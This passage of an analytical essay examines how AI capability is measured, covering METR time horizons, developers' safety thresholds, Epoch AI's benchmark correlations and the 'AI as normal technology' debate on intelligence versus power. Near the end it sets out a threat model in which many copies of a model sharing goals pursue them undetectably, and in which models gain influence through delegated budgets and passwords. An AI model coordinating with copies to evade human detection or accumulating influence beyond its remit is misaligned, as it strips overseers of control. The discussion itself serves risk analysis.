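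The horizons have grown quickly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that such abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR had warned in May that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

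The exact horizons depend on how analysts treat the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

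Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon may also reflect unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

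More importantly for risk, METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Its November update added tasks that depend more on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), from Newsroom America, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

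Work inside companies shows a similar shortfall. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated time horizons from models' general benchmark scores and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, and METR has found that agents do worse when tasks are messy and when people judge the whole result. This shortfall is reassuring about attacks that require months of judgment, such as infiltrating an organisation by winning people's trust, but less so about hacking, where an attacker can often tell immediately whether a step has worked.

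### What triggers safeguards

Developers' safety policies mostly set their thresholds by what a model would let people do, rather than by a test score. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. Anthropic used a similar threshold for Claude Opus 4. Knowledge tests serve as a screen, since a model that knows little about virology can't give much useful advice about it, but a high score doesn't show how much the model would help a novice.

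Companies have disagreed about how to handle persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the categories in its framework that could trigger safeguards, and left it to other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes the results-based threshold Anthropic uses for AI that speeds up AI research. Under a policy in effect since July 2026, a model generation crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. AI's contribution, not just extra computing power, must also be a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

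Cotra's main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment's central estimate is that the pace roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

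A threshold based on results comes closer to measuring danger than any benchmark does, because results reflect everything that helps or hinders a model in practice. But a threshold such as a measured doubling in the pace of research is met only after the change has begun. A knowledge test can warn of danger before anyone has used the model, though it will sometimes give false alarms.

### Whether the two kinds of score rise together

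If knowledge and goal achievement always rose together, evaluators could skip the tests that are harder to run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on 15 benchmarks, including METR's time horizons. Models that ranked highly on one benchmark usually ranked highly on others. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks on the same subject, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks on different subjects.

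Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the causes of this pattern. The method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then does the same for the remaining variation. The main component accounted for about half of the variation. It gave every benchmark a positive weight, including 0.30 for a test of difficult science questions and 0.23 for a test of fixing software faults. Epoch treats this component as a measure of general capability.

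The next component was only borderline significant. Models scored highly on it if they were good at simulated office work, using a desktop computer and playing Factorio, a game about building factories, but were weaker at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

The evidence doesn't establish that this component separates control from prediction. Its largest negative weights are on vision and advanced mathematics, not on tests of factual knowledge, and Epoch had to fill in many missing scores using those of similar models. The component does show that two models with the same general capability can differ on agent tasks, apparently because Anthropic chose to work on those tasks.

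Even a very strong correlation wouldn't show that the abilities are inseparable. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 2 to 16 because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds, height would reveal little about vocabulary. Release date plays the same role for AI models as age does for children. Epoch notes that its scores for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

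Suppose a model's score for each of two abilities is the sum of a part that depends only on its release date and an independent part of its own. Then

correlation = V(date) / (V(date) + V(own)),

where V is the variance, a measure of how widely each part varies between models. If the part that depends on the date has a variance of 4 and each independent part has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.8. Among models released on the same day it is zero. Epoch AI says that current models do differ on time horizons and on hard mathematics, despite the high correlations over longer periods.

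Epoch describes two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving it improves every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Both worlds would produce roughly the same scores. Epoch considers the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent world, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

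The difference matters to anyone who wants to build a safe predictor. In the deep world, a system as knowledgeable as LawZero's planned Scientist AI might become a capable agent as soon as someone connected it to tools, whereas in the contingent world someone would first have to train it much further. Correlations between prediction and control in today's models can't settle which world we are in, because nearly all of their developers were trying to make them good at both.

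A low general score also can't rule out dangerous capability in an unusual system built for one purpose. Epoch AI warns that its general index may give a highly specialised model a low score even if the model is very capable in its own field. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that no single quantity captures general intelligence, so an excellent score on one kind of task doesn't guarantee ability at another. By the same reasoning, a model that makes an absurd mistake, such as miscounting the letters in a word, may still be extremely capable at something else, such as breaking into a bank's computer systems.

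### Whether power matters more than either

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), argues that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence of either kind. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge, tools and institutions. On this view, AI is another tool that adds to the power of the people who use it, so comparing an AI system with an unaided human is misleading.

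They also doubt that AI will be far better than people at most important tasks. In slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess, where people are limited by how much they can calculate and computers easily overtake them. Medical research, for example, is limited by missing knowledge, which someone has to obtain through trials. The essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

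If the essay is right, people can prevent much of the danger by limiting what AI systems can access and making society more resilient to misuse. It predicts that control will remain mainly with people and organisations, and that people's jobs will increasingly consist of supervising AI.

A weakness of comparing AI with people who use AI is that it counts every improvement in the machine as an improvement in the people. For some years after computers overtook the best human chess players, a person working with a program could still beat the program alone. Programs then improved until the person had nothing to add. The team was still at least as strong as the program, but only if the person didn't overrule it.

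Their prediction about forecasting has also become harder to defend, now that several AI systems have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The prediction hasn't clearly failed, because the systems have not outperformed the superforecasters, but a clear human advantage has disappeared in just over a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis. Their 2025 essay rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly improves very fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said the core of their thesis was its account of how technology affects society, rather than any specific prediction. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still considers the framework correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as self-improving AI. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly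 put everyone out of work.

By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and planned to study self-improvement directly (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They still think human institutions will limit the speed of change. They also see a growing gap in capability between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and note that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Their current position is therefore closer to METR's than the title of the original essay suggests.

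Patel (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many areas, Stalin was among the most intelligent people who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, physicists should be running the world, but they aren't. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people about power because they are designed to reward clever strategy, whereas a president's power comes mostly from the millions of people who accept the government as legitimate and do what it asks.

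Patel thinks intelligence brings power mainly to groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like him. Patel accepts that an AI system could have a politician's skills and drives. But developers mostly train their models on valuable tasks such as coding, and he doesn't think these skills have much to do with power. He expects companies run by AI to win through ordinary competition, rather than a single AI system to outwit everyone.

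The examples of Stalin and the physicists show that intelligence isn't sufficient for power, but they don't show that it adds little. People differ only slightly in intelligence compared with the possible difference between a person and a future AI system. Powerful people also don't have to rely on their own abilities, since a president can hire physicists. A capable AI system could likewise earn money, pay people and run other AI systems.

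Patel's point about cooperation may even make AI more worrying. A commenter on Patel's essay argues that thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable model, all with the same goals, could pursue those goals in ways people would struggle to prevent or even detect. Human organisations spend years recruiting members and building trust, but a company can start another copy of a model in minutes. Copies won't necessarily cooperate, because each may have instructions from a different user. They also share weaknesses, so a trick that defeats one may defeat them all, as the ring of stones would have defeated any copy of KataGo.

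Narayanan and Kapoor use "power" to mean something close to available influence. They are right that it limits the harm a system can do at a given moment, and that a good test score doesn't give a system access to anything. But the limit changes as people give systems more access. OpenAI tells customers in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that they can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. An importer has little reason to let a model place its orders if a simple rule would do better, however well the model understands shipping. Once the model does better than the importer's own staff, the importer profits by giving it the budget and the passwords. The model then gains influence because it is good at its job, whether or not it tends to seek influence.
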